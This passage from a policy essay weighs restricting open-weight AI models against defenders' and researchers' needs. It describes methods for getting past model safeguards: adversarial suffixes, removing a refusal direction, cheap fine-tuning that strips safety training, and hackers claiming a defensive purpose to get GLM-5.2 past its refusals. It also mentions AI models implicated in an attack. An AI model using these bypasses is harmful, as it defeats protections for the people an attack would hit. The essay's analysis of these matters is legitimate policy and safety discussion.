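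| | GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers | Anthropic's programme in July | Anthropic's programme in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | One open model | Opus and Sonnet, but not Fable | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| Target time for a decision | No application | 2 business days | 7 business days |
| Attack data | Stays with the company | Anthropic keeps it for a time | The same, with some exceptions |
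| Blocked work | No outside filter, though the model may refuse | Possible even after approval | Anything outside the approved tier |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July. If it had applied to Anthropic that Monday, it could have expected an answer on Wednesday, which is slow during an attack. Applying months earlier would have avoided the wait. OpenAI's similar programme reduces refusals for analysing malicious software, which is close to what Hugging Face needed, but OpenAI admitted the company only after the attack.

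Hugging Face could probably have done much of the analysis on a hosted model if it had been approved in advance, but it would still have had to send stolen credentials and other sensitive data to an outside company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would unknowingly have sent the evidence to the company whose models were responsible. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep such data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce this problem. But it can turn applicants down because of the country they operate in or the customers they serve, so some genuine defenders will not qualify.

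A small hospital is unlikely to have the server or the staff needed to run GLM-5.2 locally. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model before an attack, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the quickest way to supply them (Forlini 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

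The best reply is that attackers were using GLM-5.2 too. Three weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers were sharing ways to get around the model's refusals. Some only had to tell it that they wanted to protect their company from attack. Because the model is open, no provider could ban these hackers from using it.

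The case also somewhat supports delaying publication. GLM-5.2 was about a month old and worse at hacking than the best closed models, but it could still reconstruct what those models had done. Defenders may not need the newest model to read logs, though they probably need something closer to it to find unknown flaws before an attacker does.

### Which research needs the weights

Some safety research requires experiments that companies hosting AI models don't normally allow. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. They used the weights of Vicuna, a small open model, to calculate which changes to a string made the model more likely to comply. Many of the resulting strings also worked on closed models such as GPT-3.5, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

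In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared how 13 open models processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single internal pattern that largely controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The finding helped explain why refusal training is fragile, but it also gave people an easy way to remove refusals from downloadable models, which many have used.

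Researchers also needed weights to test tamper resistance and watermarks built into open models. But these tests are a weaker argument for publishing weights, because they mostly address problems that publication creates.

Researchers have also removed safeguards without access to a model's weights. Gomes describes a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than 20 cents.

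Supervised access could make more of this work possible without publishing the weights. A researcher would send an experiment to the host, which would run it on the weights and return only the results. This is technically feasible, since the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets scientists remotely examine and change the internal calculations of large open models. It is harder to get companies to offer this access to closed models on terms that critics can accept.

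OpenAI's response to the July attack shows why a researcher who suspects a company of hiding a problem can't rely on that company's invitation to investigate. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and the groups promised to publish the terms of their engagement. This allowed more outside scrutiny than usual. But OpenAI chose the assessors and had already withdrawn the prototype from research.

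Supervised access could replace publishing a model's weights only if someone other than the developer chose the researchers, and the researchers had a right to publish unwelcome results. The host would also have to keep old models available so that others could repeat the experiments. Until companies accept such terms, withholding weights will prevent some research.

Researchers would lose less if governments restricted only the most capable models. Zou and colleagues, for example, worked with models of 7 and 13 billion weights. Researchers could keep using models of that size, though they would need access to larger ones to learn whether their results hold there.

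### Who gains power from restriction

The argument about power goes back at least to *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, was responding to a proposal to set safety standards for powerful models and possibly license their development. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. He concluded that a regulator who demands safety will let the public use only a restricted service, while a few companies keep the full model.

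Howard also argued that if AI becomes extremely powerful, people with the full model will have a huge advantage over everyone else, and their lead will grow because they can use it to build better models. He expected rivals to try to steal the weights, spend about $100 million training their own model, or gain positions of power at the companies and agencies in control. He feared that these groups could become more powerful than any state. He proposed regulating dangerous uses instead, and securing sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA.

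Some of this now looks accurate. Anthropic gives its most permissive level of access only to organisations that it reviews together with the American government, and in June 2026 that government cut off Fable 5's users worldwide with one letter. Restriction would also be hardest on countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and only 30 had any that offered chips used for AI.

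Howard also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The July attack is strong evidence against basing any law on that distinction between development and use, because OpenAI was testing models internally and a rule covering only products in use would have missed them.

Open weights also redistribute less power than Howard hoped. Leading companies mostly keep their best models private, so downloadable models only limit their lead to months. The few developers that release strong open models can also stop doing so at any time.

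In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter Microsoft published on 24 July 2026, industry signatories argued that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and avoid "single points of failure". They conceded that altered versions of published models are hard to trace, but still opposed a ban. They also asked the government to give researchers and new companies more access to computing power.

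The letter began with 25 signatories, and The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. The list later grew to more than 200, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. According to The Decoder, many signatories also want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. In a separate letter of 22 July, described by the Atlantic Council, Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called a ban "a tax on intelligence". New companies save money by using open models.

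Some companies also stand to gain from restriction. The Decoder relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. If the report is right, OpenAI lobbied for this despite signing the letter. Anthropic's chief executive has publicly opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't determine whether those claims are true.

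The main objection to spreading power this way is that people who want to do harm gain it too. Howard accepted that some people would misuse open models but expected the many working on defence to outweigh them. That is plausible for software flaws, which defenders can often repair quickly, but much less so for a pandemic virus.

Governments can also limit corporate power without making every model public, by enforcing competition law, paying for public computing centres or requiring hosts to serve customers on fair terms. These measures would do little to stop a government from abusing its own control over hosts, so people who most fear such abuse have the strongest reason to want copies of models that nobody can switch off.

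### Release in tiers, or after a delay

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that they can control its risks. Access to more dangerous models would be restricted in some form. Such a system could leave most models unrestricted. Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, so it makes little sense to treat all open models alike.

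Tiers would need an agreed test and someone independent to run it. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also noted that Meta had released its most advanced models without publishing an assessment against its own safety rules. The test would have to measure what a model can do after hostile retraining, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did. A regulator would also need the power to block a release, because otherwise the developer could ignore a poor result.

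Licence terms are a poor substitute for that power. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

A developer could instead offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights some months later. Meanwhile, the developer could watch how people misuse the model, and software companies could fix the flaws the model can find. The delay needs a purpose and a condition for ending it. For example, a developer might wait until most users of a browser had installed the fixes.

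Delaying open releases also works only if many developers take part. If the Chinese developers alone held back their models, anyone could still download the best American open model, which was less than three months behind theirs in December 2026.

If developers send the weights to selected researchers and defenders during the wait, the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did when they were shared this way. Supervised access on the developer's servers would be safer, but it would not help defenders who can't send attack data outside their organisation.

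Gomes would rather build controls into chips. One set of rules would require new AI chips to keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to a licensing authority. Chips that failed to do so would run at reduced performance. This would require the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, and older chips without the controls would keep working for years. Gomes would also tie each copy of the most capable models to approved hardware to prevent unauthorised copying. People could then no longer freely download and run those models, so this alternative to restriction would still end open release for the models that cause the most concern.
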